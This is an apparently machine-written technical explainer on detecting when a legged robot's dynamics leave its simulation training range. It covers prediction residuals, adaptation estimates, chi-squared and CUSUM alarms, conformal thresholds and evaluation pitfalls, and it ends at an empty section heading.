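# Prediction errors and adaptation estimates as alarms for robot dynamics outside the training range

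## What are the two signals, and what does "out of range" mean for a robot?

Run-time monitoring of robot dynamics means checking, while a robot moves, whether its body and the ground still behave as they did in the simulator where its controller learned to walk. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the robot's present state (joint angles, joint speeds and body tilt) and present command into its next state. A heavy load, a slick floor or a worn motor changes that rule. Engineers train many controllers entirely in simulation, where a fall does no damage, and then run them on hardware whose physics nobody has measured exactly, so some mismatch exists from the first step. Monitoring aims to detect, from on-board measurements, when that mismatch exceeds what the training covered.

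Roboticists call the learned controller a *policy*. It is a function, usually a neural network, that maps observations to commands. In *GRAM*, Queeney, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained several policies for the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. Fifty times a second, each policy reads the joint angles and speeds, the direction of gravity and the body's rotation rate, and outputs a target angle for each of the twelve joints. A simpler controller converts these targets into motor torques.

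Training on one exact simulated robot would tie the policy to that robot's quirks. The usual remedy is *domain randomization*: training in simulation while physical parameters such as mass and friction come at random from set ranges. The designer defines a whole family of simulators, as *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) describes it, and draws one member at the start of each episode. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, write the goal as

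$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\,[J(\pi_\theta;\xi)]$$

where $\xi$ is the list of physical parameters, $p$ the distribution they come from, and $J$ the reward that the policy $\pi$ with weights $\theta$ can expect in the simulator with those parameters. Training looks for the weights that do best on average over the family.

The *training range* is the set of parameter values from which domain randomization draws. For the Go2, added mass ranged from −1 to 3 kg and friction from 0.05 to 4.5 times its nominal value. Each of the twelve motors had a strength multiple between 0.8 and 1.2, and each of the twelve joint angles had a bias of up to 0.1 radians. With these 26 parameters, the range is a box in 26 dimensions. All training took place on flat, solid ground.

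*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that randomization in general does not guarantee that the real robot lies inside the training range. Making the range very wide is not a good solution, because a policy trained on very different bodies tends to settle on cautious movements that work passably for all of them. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), it may then behave conservatively even on the nominal robot. Designers therefore pick moderate ranges and accept that a robot may leave them.

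### The two signals

One signal is the *prediction residual*. A dynamics model, often a second network running beside the policy, takes the current state $s_t$ and command $a_t$ and predicts the next state $\hat{s}_{t+1}$. The sensors measure the actual next state a fiftieth of a second later, and the residual is the difference, $r_t = s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1}$. If the model predicts a knee angle of 0.80 radians and the sensor reads 0.74, the knee's residual is −0.06. Noise makes residuals nonzero even on a healthy robot, so an alarm needs a threshold. Danesh and Fern (2021) used this principle in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* to build detectors meant to detect when a process stops following the dynamics of its training data.

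How long a change in the robot keeps producing prediction errors depends on whether the predictor adapts. A *fixed predictor* stays the same throughout deployment. If it was trained on data from a lightly loaded Go2, a 9 kg load should keep producing errors for as long as the robot carries it. An *adaptive predictor* either receives updates during deployment or takes a current estimate of the robot's parameters as an input. Its predictions may begin to account for the sagging legs, and the residual then shrinks even though the robot is still carrying the load.

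The other signal comes from an *adaptation module*, a network that many walking robots already use. It estimates the current dynamics from a short history of states and commands and passes the estimate to the policy. A joint never moves exactly as commanded, and the discrepancy depends on things like load, friction and motor strength, so the history holds information about all of these. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trains such a module in simulation for the A1, another Unitree quadruped, which weighs about 12 kg. The module turns the last half second of history into eight numbers, which the policy uses to adjust the robot's gait. An alarm can compare the same eight numbers with the values that the module produced across the training range.

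Those eight numbers form a *latent estimate*, a learned vector whose components have no units and do not correspond to named physical quantities. An *explicit estimate* is a set of named quantities, such as 2.1 kg of added mass and 0.8 times the nominal friction, which a person can compare directly with the training limits. In simulations by Kumar and colleagues, however, the robot succeeded in 56.5% of episodes with a module that predicted the physical parameters, compared with 73.5% with the latent estimate.

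Both forms depend on *excitation*, the variety of motion in the recorded history, which determines which parameters the module can tell apart. If a Go2 stands still, its history contains almost no information about how slippery the floor is, because its feet never slide. More motion does not always help. *Physical AI* notes that different combinations of motor strength, payload and controller gain can produce nearly identical trajectories.

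### Two ways of being outside the range

In the plainest sense, a robot is "out of range" when a randomized parameter takes a value beyond its training limits. An example is a Go2 carrying 9 kg on its back when the simulator's added-mass parameter went no higher than 3 kg in training. An accurate explicit estimate of the added mass would be 9 kg, and comparing it with the 3 kg limit would show that the robot is out of range.

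The designer chooses where this boundary lies, and the choice has little to do with physics. Queeney and colleagues also trained policies with added masses from −1 to 9 kg, so the same load was within the training range for those policies. In simulation at 9 kg, the policy with an adaptation module performed worse than a more defensive policy when trained on the narrower range, but better than every other method they compared when trained on the wider one.

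Suppose the robot now walks off a ramp onto foam. None of the 26 parameters describes how far a surface gives way under a foot. Gear backlash is a similar case inside the robot. Play between the teeth lets the motor turn a little before the joint follows, and a simulator with rigid, gapless gears has no setting for it. These are *unmodeled effects*, physical influences that none of the simulator's randomized parameters represent. The Shanghai team also distinguishes a simulator with wrong parameters from one that lacks a mechanism, and points out that no parameter value can fix a model that omits a twisting cable or a soft gripper pad. Widening the ranges therefore does not help. A different survey with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), states that neither narrow nor broad randomization covers unmodeled contact or execution effects.

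Let the simulator compute the next state as $f(s_t, a_t; \xi)$. For the 9 kg load, some $\xi$ outside the box reproduces the real motion about as well as the simulator ever does. For the foam, there may be no $\xi$ that does this, inside or outside the box.

Unmodeled effects are harder for a range check to detect because no estimated parameter represents them. The module estimates only mass, friction, motor strength and joint bias, since only those varied in its training. When a foot sinks into foam, the module might estimate a somewhat heavier body. If the estimate rises by 2 kg, it stays well within the limits and the check raises no alarm. If it rises by 5 kg, the check raises an alarm, but the estimate wrongly points to mass as the cause. An adaptive predictor can also miss the foam in the 2 kg case through *absorption*, in which a shift in the estimated parameters accounts for the unmodeled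 effect and keeps the residual small. A fixed predictor needs no parameter for foam, because its residual grows whenever the next state differs enough from the prediction, whatever the cause.

Some conditions fall between the two kinds. Queeney and colleagues count a slippery whiteboard among the conditions far from training, although the friction in training went down to a twentieth of its nominal value, which quite possibly covers a whiteboard. But the robot lost its grip suddenly, between one step and the next, and they report that many of the adaptive policy's failures came when the dynamics changed in the middle of a trial. A list of parameter limits doesn't specify how suddenly a value may change. Kumar and colleagues included sudden changes in training by redrawing the parameters with a probability of 0.4% at every time step, or about once every two and a half seconds.

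### Unfamiliar dynamics and failure are different things

Hardware trials by Queeney and colleagues show how much an alarm for unfamiliar dynamics can differ from a forecast of a fall. The robot had to walk six metres, five times in each condition. One policy used an adaptation module, while a second, "robust" policy had no such module and was trained while a simulated adversary pushed the robot.

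| Condition | Relation to the training range | Adaptive policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kg payload | beyond the 3 kg limit | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Ramp, then foam | no parameter for slope or softness | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Slippery whiteboard | friction varied, perhaps this far | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Frozen back hip | no parameter for a locked joint | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 5° incline | no parameter for slope | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
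| 5° decline | no parameter for slope | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The dynamics with a 9 kg payload were equally unfamiliar to both policies, but only one policy failed, and it did so in every trial. The frozen hip was also unfamiliar, yet it stopped neither policy. There were only five trials per policy in each condition, but Kumar and colleagues also found that a robot can succeed outside its training range. Their A1 robot trained with payloads of up to 6 kg and carried up to 12 kg, its own body weight, with a high success rate. It also crossed a memory-foam mattress in every trial, although its simulated training included no soft ground.

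Robots can also fail when the dynamics are familiar. A Go2 carrying 2 kg on dry concrete can still trip over its own leg. Such failures are best documented in robots that act on camera images, where the unfamiliar thing is usually what the camera sees. *RoboMD* (2024) reports that many failures of these robots occur within the training distribution. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) sorts runs into four groups, familiar or unfamiliar and successful or failed. Unfamiliar successes and familiar failures cause trouble for a failure predictor. One monitor in the paper's comparison, which measured only how far the camera features were from familiar ones, flagged about three quarters of the successful runs.

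Danesh and Fern chose disturbances that their simulated robots would survive for a while, because a fall is trivial to detect and they wanted the alarm to sound before one happened. Their one-legged hopper earned an average reward of 2,678 under normal conditions and between 1,474 and 1,951 under the various disturbances, so it was doing clearly worse but had not collapsed.

### How to score an alarm

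*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The monitor's *detection rate*, the share of abnormal runs that raise an alarm, was 89% (56 of 63). Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of normal runs that raise one, was 7% (1 of 15). With only 15 normal runs, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to about 30%.

Some papers compute the same two rates per time step, which makes a large difference. At 50 steps a second, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step means three false alarms a minute.

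Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the *AUROC*, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. For example, suppose the abnormal scores are 9, 6 and 4 and the normal scores are 5 and 2. The abnormal score is higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 when every abnormal case scores higher than every normal one.

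A monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless in practice. In simulation, Munn and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.92 for their own monitor and 0.77 for the best competitor. When they set the thresholds so that only 0.5% of normal runs raised an alarm, which is closer to what an operator would tolerate, their monitor's detection rate was 72% and the competitor's was 38%.

These figures can't be interpreted without a definition of "abnormal". Munn and colleagues counted a run as abnormal if they had introduced a disturbance, while Römer and colleagues counted it as abnormal if the task failed. The adaptive policy reached the goal in all fifteen of its runs with the frozen hip and on the two slopes. If an alarm had sounded in every one of those runs, it would have had a 100% detection rate as a detector of changed dynamics, but a 100% false-alarm rate as a predictor of failure.

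## How is a prediction residual computed and turned into an alarm?

A residual alarm needs a predictor, a score that reduces the residual to one number, and a threshold for that score. Most alarms also combine scores over several time steps. The predictor matters most, because the residual includes its errors as well as the effects of any change in the robot.

### Predicting from rigid-body physics

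Engineers can write a predictor down from mechanics, without any training. For a robot arm with joint angles $q$, the equation of motion is

$$M(q)\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\dot q + g(q) = \tau_m + \tau_{ext}$$

Here $M$ is the inertia matrix, $C\dot q$ contains the centrifugal and Coriolis torques, $g$ is gravity and $\tau_m$ the motor torque. The last term, $\tau_{ext}$, collects the torques the model leaves out, such as a hand pushing on the arm or an unknown load. The equation omits friction for now.

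Solving this equation for $\tau_{ext}$ requires the joint accelerations, but robots typically measure only joint angles. Differentiating the angles twice amplifies noise. At 1,000 readings a second, an error of 0.0001 radians in one reading produces an error of at least 100 rad/s² in the computed acceleration.

Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, recommend a method that avoids accelerations, the *generalized-momentum observer*. It starts from the momentum $p = M(q)\dot q$, whose rate of change is $\dot p = M\ddot q + \dot M\dot q$. The equation of motion supplies $M\ddot q$, and for rigid robots $\dot M = C + C^T$. Substituting both gives

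$$\dot p = \tau_m + C^T\dot q - g + \tau_{ext}$$

The acceleration has disappeared. Everything on the right except $\tau_{ext}$ follows from joint angles, joint speeds and motor torques. The observer integrates a prediction $\hat p$ of the momentum alongside the real motion, starting from $\hat p(0) = p(0)$:

$$\dot{\hat p} = \tau_m + C^T\dot q - g + r, \qquad r = K(p - \hat p)$$

The residual $r$ is the gap between actual and predicted momentum, multiplied by a gain $K$ that turns it into a torque. Differentiating $r$ and inserting the two expressions for $\dot p$ and $\dot{\hat p}$ cancels every known term and leaves

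$$\dot r = K(\tau_{ext} - r)$$

This is the equation of a low-pass filter, so the residual is a smoothed copy of the external torque. If a constant torque $\tau$ starts at time zero, the residual follows $\tau(1 - e^{-Kt})$. With a gain $K$ of 50 per second, it reaches 63% of the true torque after 20 milliseconds and 95% after 60. Each joint has its own filter, so an external torque at one joint does not affect the residuals of the others.

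The method began as a way to detect faulty motors. De Luca's *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)* lists his 2003 paper with Mattone on actuator failures. A motor that delivers 90% of the commanded torque has the same effect on the observer as an external torque equal to 10% of the command in the opposite direction. De Luca tested a 10% power loss lasting 0.3 seconds on a two-link robot. The fault is visible in the filtered residual but not in the plots of joint position and commanded torque.

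A changed load shows up just as clearly in the residuals. Haddadin and colleagues attached 2.4 kg to the end of an arm without accounting for it in the controller. They used the residuals to reconstruct a steady vertical force of about 23.5 newtons, the weight of 2.4 kg, even while the arm moved.

The gain $K$ determines how quickly the alarm responds. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) explains that high gains let noise through and cause false alarms, while low gains delay the residual so much that the monitor misses contacts. In noise-free simulations, Haddadin and colleagues needed a gain of at least 500 per second for an almost immediate response. On their real arms, noise, model errors and communication delays limited the gain to between 25 and 75 per second. When one of these arms hit a crash-test dummy's head at 2 m/s, the alarm came about 5 milliseconds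 after the contact force began to rise, in a contact that lasted about 10 milliseconds.

Besides sensor noise, slightly wrong masses and poorly modeled friction add to the residual of an undisturbed robot. *Robot Collisions* offers a high-pass filter as one remedy. Model errors change the residual slowly and impacts change it suddenly, so the filter removes the effect of the errors and keeps that of the impacts. This suits collision detection, but an alarm for changed dynamics would miss a heavy payload or a worn motor, because the filter would also remove the slowly changing residual they produce.

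When a robot walks, the ground exerts external forces on its feet at every step. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) therefore splits the estimated force on each link into a part due to collisions and a part due to all other disturbances. Joint torques alone may not be enough to identify a contact. As *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) points out, a contact on a two-joint leg moving in a plane has three unknowns (two force components and a position), but the leg provides only two torque measurements. As a result, many different contacts fit the same residual.

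### Predicting with a Kalman filter

Sensors rarely measure the whole state. Legged robots usually have no direct sensor for forward speed, for example, and have to infer it from other measurements. A *Kalman filter* does this by alternating between prediction and correction. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, use the standard linear form, here with $H$ for the matrix that maps states to measurements:

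$$\hat x_{k+1} = F\hat x_k + Gu_k + L\,(y_k - H\hat x_k)$$

The filter predicts the measurement $y_k$ as $H\hat x_k$. The residual is the difference $r_k = y_k - H\hat x_k$, called the *innovation*. The filter also multiplies it by the gain $L$ to correct the next state estimate. If the linear model is right, the innovation averages zero, and its expected size is given by the covariance $\Sigma = HPH^T + R$, where $P$ is the uncertainty of the state estimate and $R$ is the sensor noise.

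The Kalman filter's gain minimizes the error of the state estimate, which is a different goal from detecting faults. *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023) identifies several cases in which another residual gives a better combination of detection rate and false-alarm rate. To see how the two goals can conflict, suppose a joint is at rest, the filter's model predicts that it will stay there, and the joint's angle sensor suddenly starts reading 0.1 radians too high. With a gain of 0.5, the average innovation is 0.1 at the first step, then 0.05, then 0.025. It nearly vanishes after a few more steps because the estimated angle has moved by almost 0.1 radians. The estimate moves even though $F$ stays fixed, and an adaptive predictor can change its parameters as well.

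### Learning the predictor from data

A learned predictor is a network trained on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, a command and the next state. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) train theirs to predict the change in state instead of the next state. At short time steps the current and next states are nearly equal, so a network could predict the next state quite well by copying the current one. After training, they estimate a single covariance matrix from the residuals of normal runs.

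A single matrix treats every moment alike, although a foot striking the ground is much harder to predict than a leg swinging freely. Many networks therefore output a variance $\sigma^2$ as well as a mean $\mu$. Training minimizes, for each component of the next state $s'$,

$$\tfrac12\left[\frac{(s'-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log\sigma^2\right]$$

A small predicted variance makes the left-hand term large when the prediction is wrong, and a large variance increases the logarithm. The variance that best balances the two terms matches the actual spread of outcomes in that situation.

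An *ensemble* is a set of such networks, trained from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to be similar where training data was plentiful and to differ elsewhere. PEDM (Haider and colleagues, 2023), a baseline in several later studies, uses such an ensemble and scores transitions by the error of predictions sampled from it.

In *Out of Distribution Detection via Domain-Informed Gaussian Process State Space Models*, Marco, Morley and Tomlin (2023) modeled a real quadruped with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to every prediction. Building in prior knowledge from a simulator or simple physics model reduced the amount of data it needed. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and adds up the squared errors. Looking further ahead makes small effects visible. An unmodeled acceleration of 1 m/s² displaces the body by 0.2 mm in one 0.02-second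 step and by 2 cm in ten steps, although the model's own errors also accumulate over those ten steps.

### Condensing the residual into one score

A Go2's twelve joint angles give twelve residuals per step, some of them noisier than others and many of them correlated. The usual score weights them by the inverse of their normal covariance:

$$z = r^T\Sigma^{-1}r$$

For a single joint, the score is the squared residual divided by its variance, so a residual of three standard deviations scores 9. With several joints, the covariance matrix also accounts for which errors normally occur together. Suppose the hip and knee residuals each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both residuals are +1, the score is about 1. If one is +1 and the other −1, the score is 20, because the two joints rarely err this far in opposite directions.

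The score $z$ has a known distribution when the predictor is right, meaning that the residual $r$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. Multiplying $r$ by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ gives $m$ independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, where $m$ is the number of measurements. The score is the sum of their squares, so it follows a *chi-squared distribution* with $m$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $m$ and variance $2m$. The designer picks a false-alarm rate and reads the threshold from a table, regardless of the sensors' units or noise levels.

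This result does not hold when there are contact impacts. *Generalized chi-squared detector for LTI systems with non-Gaussian noise* (2019) shows how to calculate the false-alarm rate by treating the detector as a weighted combination of ordinary chi-squared detectors. The same reasoning applies to footfalls. Suppose one time step in ten contains a footfall, and the residuals at those steps have three times their usual variance. If the designer estimates one covariance from all steps and sets the threshold for 0.1% false alarms, the actual rate is about 3.6%, and nearly all of these alarms come from footfalls.

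Learned variances that are too small also raise the false alarm rate. If a network predicts half the true variance for all twelve joints, a threshold meant to give 0.1% false alarms gives 17%.

A predicted variance that is too large hides changes in the robot's dynamics. Methods that use an ensemble commonly add the disagreement among its members to the predicted variance. Suppose a joint's residual is 0.06 radians and the normal standard deviation is 0.02. The score, which is the squared residual divided by the variance, is then 9. If the ensemble's disagreement raises the standard deviation to 0.06, the score drops to 1. Marco and colleagues instead average the squared error over many sampled predictions and divide by a fixed noise variance, so widely scattered samples raise the score. The same uncertainty can therefore suppress an alarm or help trigger it, depending on the formula.

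### An example with twelve joints at 50 Hz

With twelve joints, the score averages 12 in normal operation and exceeds 32.9 on one step in a thousand. A threshold of 32.9 therefore gives about three false alarms a minute if the steps are independent.

If one joint's residual shifts by three standard deviations, perhaps because its motor has weakened, the mean score rises by 3² = 9, from 12 to 21. This is still far below the threshold of 32.9. The monitor detects the shift in only about 7.5% of steps, when random variation pushes the score over the threshold.

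Part of the problem is that the eleven healthy joints add noise to the score but no information about the faulty one. The alternative is to test each joint separately, with limits strict enough to keep the combined false-alarm rate of the twelve tests at 0.1% per step. The calculation below assumes the joints' residuals are independent.

| What changes | Steps detected by the pooled score | Steps detected by twelve separate tests |
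|---|---|---|
| One joint shifts by 3 standard deviations | 7.5% | 17% |
| All twelve joints shift by 1 standard deviation | 15% | 2% |

Pooling residuals over joints makes the alarm less sensitive to a fault in a single joint and hides which joint is responsible. But it makes the alarm much better at detecting a weak effect spread over the whole body, which a payload or a soft floor would probably cause.

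Pooling over time helps more. The average of 20 independent residuals from the same joint has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22, of the original. A shift of three original standard deviations is then about 13 standard deviations of the average, well above any reasonable threshold. Even a shift of one original standard deviation, which would raise single-step alarms only from three a minute to about seven, stands out at 4.5 standard deviations of the average.

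The window delays the alarm. Twenty steps take 0.4 seconds, and a body can fall 30 cm to the ground in a quarter of a second. A large shift can trigger the alarm before it fills the window, though. The three-standard-deviation shift crosses a 0.1% limit after about five steps, while the weaker one takes about fifteen.

Averaging also cancels errors that change sign. Gear backlash may push the residual up when the motor turns one way and down when it turns back, so the average over a stride could be close to zero. Averaging the squared scores avoids this cancellation but is less sensitive to a steady shift. Over 20 steps, the three-standard-deviation shift puts the pooled score about 8 standard deviations above normal, compared with 13 for the plain average of the one joint.

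These gains assume that residuals are independent from step to step. Real residuals often persist. For example, a wrong mass in the model produces nearly the same error from one step to the next. If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation decays geometrically with the number of steps between them, the 13 standard deviations shrink to about 5. In that case, 21% of normal windows exceed a threshold that would give 0.1% false alarms under independence. Anyone who averages over time has to measure this correlation or set the threshold directly from averaged scores.

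### Accumulating scores over time

A sliding window is the simplest way to accumulate scores. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, add up the last $\ell$ scores and show that, for independent steps, the sum is again chi-squared, with $m\ell$ degrees of freedom. For twelve joints and 20 steps, the sum has 240 degrees of freedom and a 99.9% threshold of about 313. The three-standard-deviation shift raises the mean sum from 240 to 420, so the window detects it more than 99% of the time. Mittag and colleagues also found in simulations that averaging over 20 steps separated normal from abnormal scores better than single steps did.

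The designer has to choose the window length before knowing what kind of change will occur. A short window misses weak changes, and a long one reacts late to strong ones. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, avoids a fixed length. It keeps a running total

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + z_k - b)$$

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold $\tau$, after which it starts again from zero. The bias $b$ is subtracted at every step. Without it the total could only grow, since scores are never negative, and an alarm would be certain sooner or later.

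With $b = 14$ in the twelve-joint example, the total loses 2 per step on average in normal operation and keeps returning to zero. After the three-standard-deviation shift, it gains 7 per step on average and passes a threshold of 70 after about ten steps, or 0.2 seconds. A shift of one standard deviation in a single joint raises the mean score only to 13, so the total still tends to fall and the alarm may not come for a very long time. The bias therefore sets how large a change must be to accumulate. Tunga and colleagues get the tightest detection with $b$ close to the normal mean, here 12, but the total then rises more easily in normal operation, so $\tau$ has to be higher. There is no exact formula for $\tau$. Murguia and Ruths calculate it numerically from the desired false-alarm rate.

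A cruder rule is often enough. In his power-loss experiment, De Luca declared a fault only after the residual had stayed above its threshold for 0.02 seconds, and cleared it after 0.03 seconds below. This rule ignores spikes shorter than 0.02 seconds, whatever their size. On a walking robot, it might filter out footfalls if they are shorter than the waiting time.

### Setting the threshold from normal runs

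Since the chi-squared assumptions rarely hold exactly, many designers set the threshold from data. Haddadin and colleagues record the residual during a long stretch of contact-free motion, take the largest value for each joint and add a safety margin. In one experiment they used 5% of each joint's maximum torque, which produced no false alarms anywhere in the workspace. For the strongest joints that is 9 newton-metres, slightly more than the torque from a 1.3 kg load 0.7 metres away. A margin large enough to prevent false alarms also limits how small a change the monitor can detect.

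The largest recorded value depends on how long the recording lasts. *Conformal prediction* relates the number of recorded scores to the false-alarm rate. Suppose $n$ recorded scores and one new score all come from normal operation and are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is equally likely to take any rank, so it exceeds the largest recorded score with probability at most $1/(n+1)$. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold is the recorded score with rank $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. With 999 normal scores and $\alpha$ = 0.1%, this is the largest score. With fewer than 999, no recorded score is high enough to guarantee that rate.

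The guarantee holds even if the noise isn't Gaussian and the covariance is wrong. A poor predictor still has the guaranteed false-alarm rate, though it may detect very little. But that rate is an average over all normal operation. If a tenth of that operation is on gravel and the rest on concrete, a monitor with 1% false alarms overall might have 10% on gravel and none on concrete.

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a robot's scores. Consecutive steps resemble each other, and Mittag and colleagues found that normal scores drift during an episode, so late scores are not interchangeable with early ones. One solution is to take a single number from each run, such as its highest score, and treat whole runs as exchangeable. This is far more plausible if the runs have similar lengths and conditions, but it takes 99 normal runs to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1% per run. Calibrating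 in simulation also breaks the assumption, because real motors and floors differ from simulated ones. A healthy robot's scores may therefore constantly exceed a threshold set in simulation.

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal thresholds to transitions. Its detector contains five *conditional variational autoencoders*, networks that each compress the observed next state into a few random numbers and then reconstruct it, with the current state as additional input. Because the networks are trained on normal transitions, they should reconstruct familiar transitions better than unfamiliar ones. The detector therefore uses the reconstruction error in place of the prediction error. To calibrate it, Prashant and colleagues pool the errors of all five networks over many normal steps, sort them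 and choose a threshold from the list. The detector raises an alarm only when all five errors reach that threshold.

They tested the detector on 2,000 episodes of each simulated task. Half of the episodes were unaltered, a quarter had random disturbances added to the commands, and a quarter had random changes to physical parameters such as mass and gravity. The table compares their detector's AUROC with PEDM's.

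| Task | Changed parameters: autoencoders | Changed parameters: PEDM | Disturbed commands: autoencoders | Disturbed commands: PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.714 | 0.632 | 0.809 | 0.663 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 0.860 | 0.853 | 0.768 | 0.744 |
| Pendulum | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.770 | 0.712 |
| Cart with pole | 0.737 | 0.647 | 0.757 | 0.733 |

Changed parameters are the case closest to a robot outside its training range. The autoencoders detected them clearly better than PEDM on two tasks and about equally well on the other two, but none of the scores is impressive. Some of the misses were probably unavoidable, because the randomly chosen parameters could fall close to their original values.

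Prashant and colleagues claim a guaranteed detection rate of $1-\delta$, where the designer chooses $\delta$. But they calculate the threshold from normal transitions alone, which can guarantee a limit on false alarms but not a detection rate. For $\delta$ = 5%, they set the threshold so low that about 95% of normal errors exceed it. Abnormal errors exceed it at least as often only if they tend to be at least as large as normal ones, and nothing ensures that they are. A heavily loaded robot, for example, may move more slowly and be easier to predict. They acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate. To reduce false alarms, they require all five networks to agree, which also weakens the guarantee. If each network misses 5% of abnormal transitions, and the misses fall on different transitions, all five agree on only 75%. The AUROC doesn't show whether the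 detection rate is met, because it doesn't depend on any particular threshold.

### Why a large residual is ambiguous

Even when a residual exceeds the threshold for reasons other than noise, that doesn't establish that the dynamics have changed. Mittag and colleagues point out that a large residual can come from an abnormal transition or from a normal one that is hard to predict. For example, a robot's foot might hold half the time and slip half the time when it lands on the edge of a step. A network trained to minimize squared error predicts something in between, which never happens. Its residual is therefore large on every such landing, even though the robot and the step haven't changed since training.

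A variance that depends on the situation lowers the score on those landings. It also makes the monitor less sensitive there, and the first sign that a floor has become more slippery might appear at such a step edge.

Unfamiliar states also cause large residuals. If someone shoves the robot into a posture it never reached in training, a learned predictor has to extrapolate and may be far off, even though masses and friction haven't changed. Prashant and colleagues deliberately count rarely visited states as abnormal too, so an alarm from their detector could mean either an unfamiliar state or changed physics. Comparing the predictions of an ensemble of networks can help tell these apart. If the networks all predict the same motion but the robot moves very differently, this suggests that the physics has changed. If their predictions disagree, the error may only reflect a lack of training data.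 This test can fail, because networks trained on the same data can share the same mistake.

Physics-based predictors extrapolate better to new postures, but their residuals can still have more than one explanation. Haddadin and colleagues note that joint friction varies with load, temperature and time. Without a good friction model, a momentum observer may produce similar residuals when the gearboxes are cold and when the robot has picked up a small load.

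## How well do residual alarms detect changed dynamics in experiments?

Danesh and Fern (2021) found that changed physics is harder to detect than corrupted sensors. Their benchmark used seven simulated bodies, from a cart balancing a pole to a four-legged "ant". In each test run, a trained policy controlled the body, and one of eight disturbances began at a random moment. Four disturbances corrupted the sensors, for example by adding noise or setting a reading to zero. The other four were wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and altered body parts, such as a weaker motor or a longer pole.

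Averaged over the four kinds of predictor they tested, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults, depending on the body, but only between 0.77 and 0.83 for changed physics. The physics changes were harder to detect even though they did more damage. The one-legged hopper lost 40% to 45% of its reward under the physics changes, compared with 27% to 34% under the sensor faults.

One likely reason is that changed dynamics can have a smaller effect in a single step than a sensor fault. A sensor that suddenly reads zero can produce a jump that no real motion would. Raising gravity from 9.8 to 10.5 m/s², the top of the range for the walking bodies, changes a falling body's speed by only 0.014 m/s in a fiftieth of a second.

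Recurrent memory and ensembles both improved detection in Danesh and Fern's experiments. When they replaced their best predictor's recurrent memory (an internal state the network carries from step to step) with a fixed window of past observations, its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.78 on a two-link pendulum and from 0.87 to 0.80 on the ant. Using five networks instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.08.

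With a CUSUM rule applied to the scores, the monitors raised false alarms on 7% to 20% of normal steps, which Danesh and Fern themselves consider too many for practical use. Such rates also make the short detection delays unimpressive. On average, the alarm for changed physics came five to seven steps after the change, while a monitor that raised alarms at random on 10% of steps would take only ten.

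### Scores that rise when nothing is wrong

Danesh and Fern compared the scores after each disturbance with the scores before it in the same run. Mittag and colleagues show that this comparison can make a useless detector look good. A learned model's errors often grow during a run, particularly around contacts and near the end, and the disturbed steps always come after the undisturbed ones.

Suppose a lander's score is normally about 2 at step 100 and about 5 at step 300, when the lander is close to the ground. Even if a disturbance at step 167 has no effect on the score, comparing step 300 with step 100 still shows a rise from about 2 to about 5, which looks like a clear detection.

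Their remedy is *matched-time evaluation*. For every disturbed run, they simulate a clean run with the same random seed and compare the two at the same time step. In the example, this compares 5 with 5, and the AUROC falls to 0.5, as it should.

The correction can be large. In their earlier benchmark on a simulated lunar lander, a detector based on how quickly nearby trajectories diverge had an AUROC of 0.90 under the usual comparison but 0.54 under the matched one, because it had mostly been detecting the passage of time. Mittag and colleagues later labelled the last two thirds of undisturbed runs as "abnormal" and tested fifteen detectors on them. Eight, including their own, appeared to detect a disturbance.

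Danesh and Fern's results may have the same problem. Starting the disturbance at a random moment does not remove it, so even 0.77 to 0.83 may be optimistic for changed physics. On real hardware the remedy is only approximate, because nobody can repeat a walk with exactly the same footfalls and sensor noise. The closest substitute is to compare the run with several normal runs at the same point on the same route.

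### Fifteen detectors compared with clean twins

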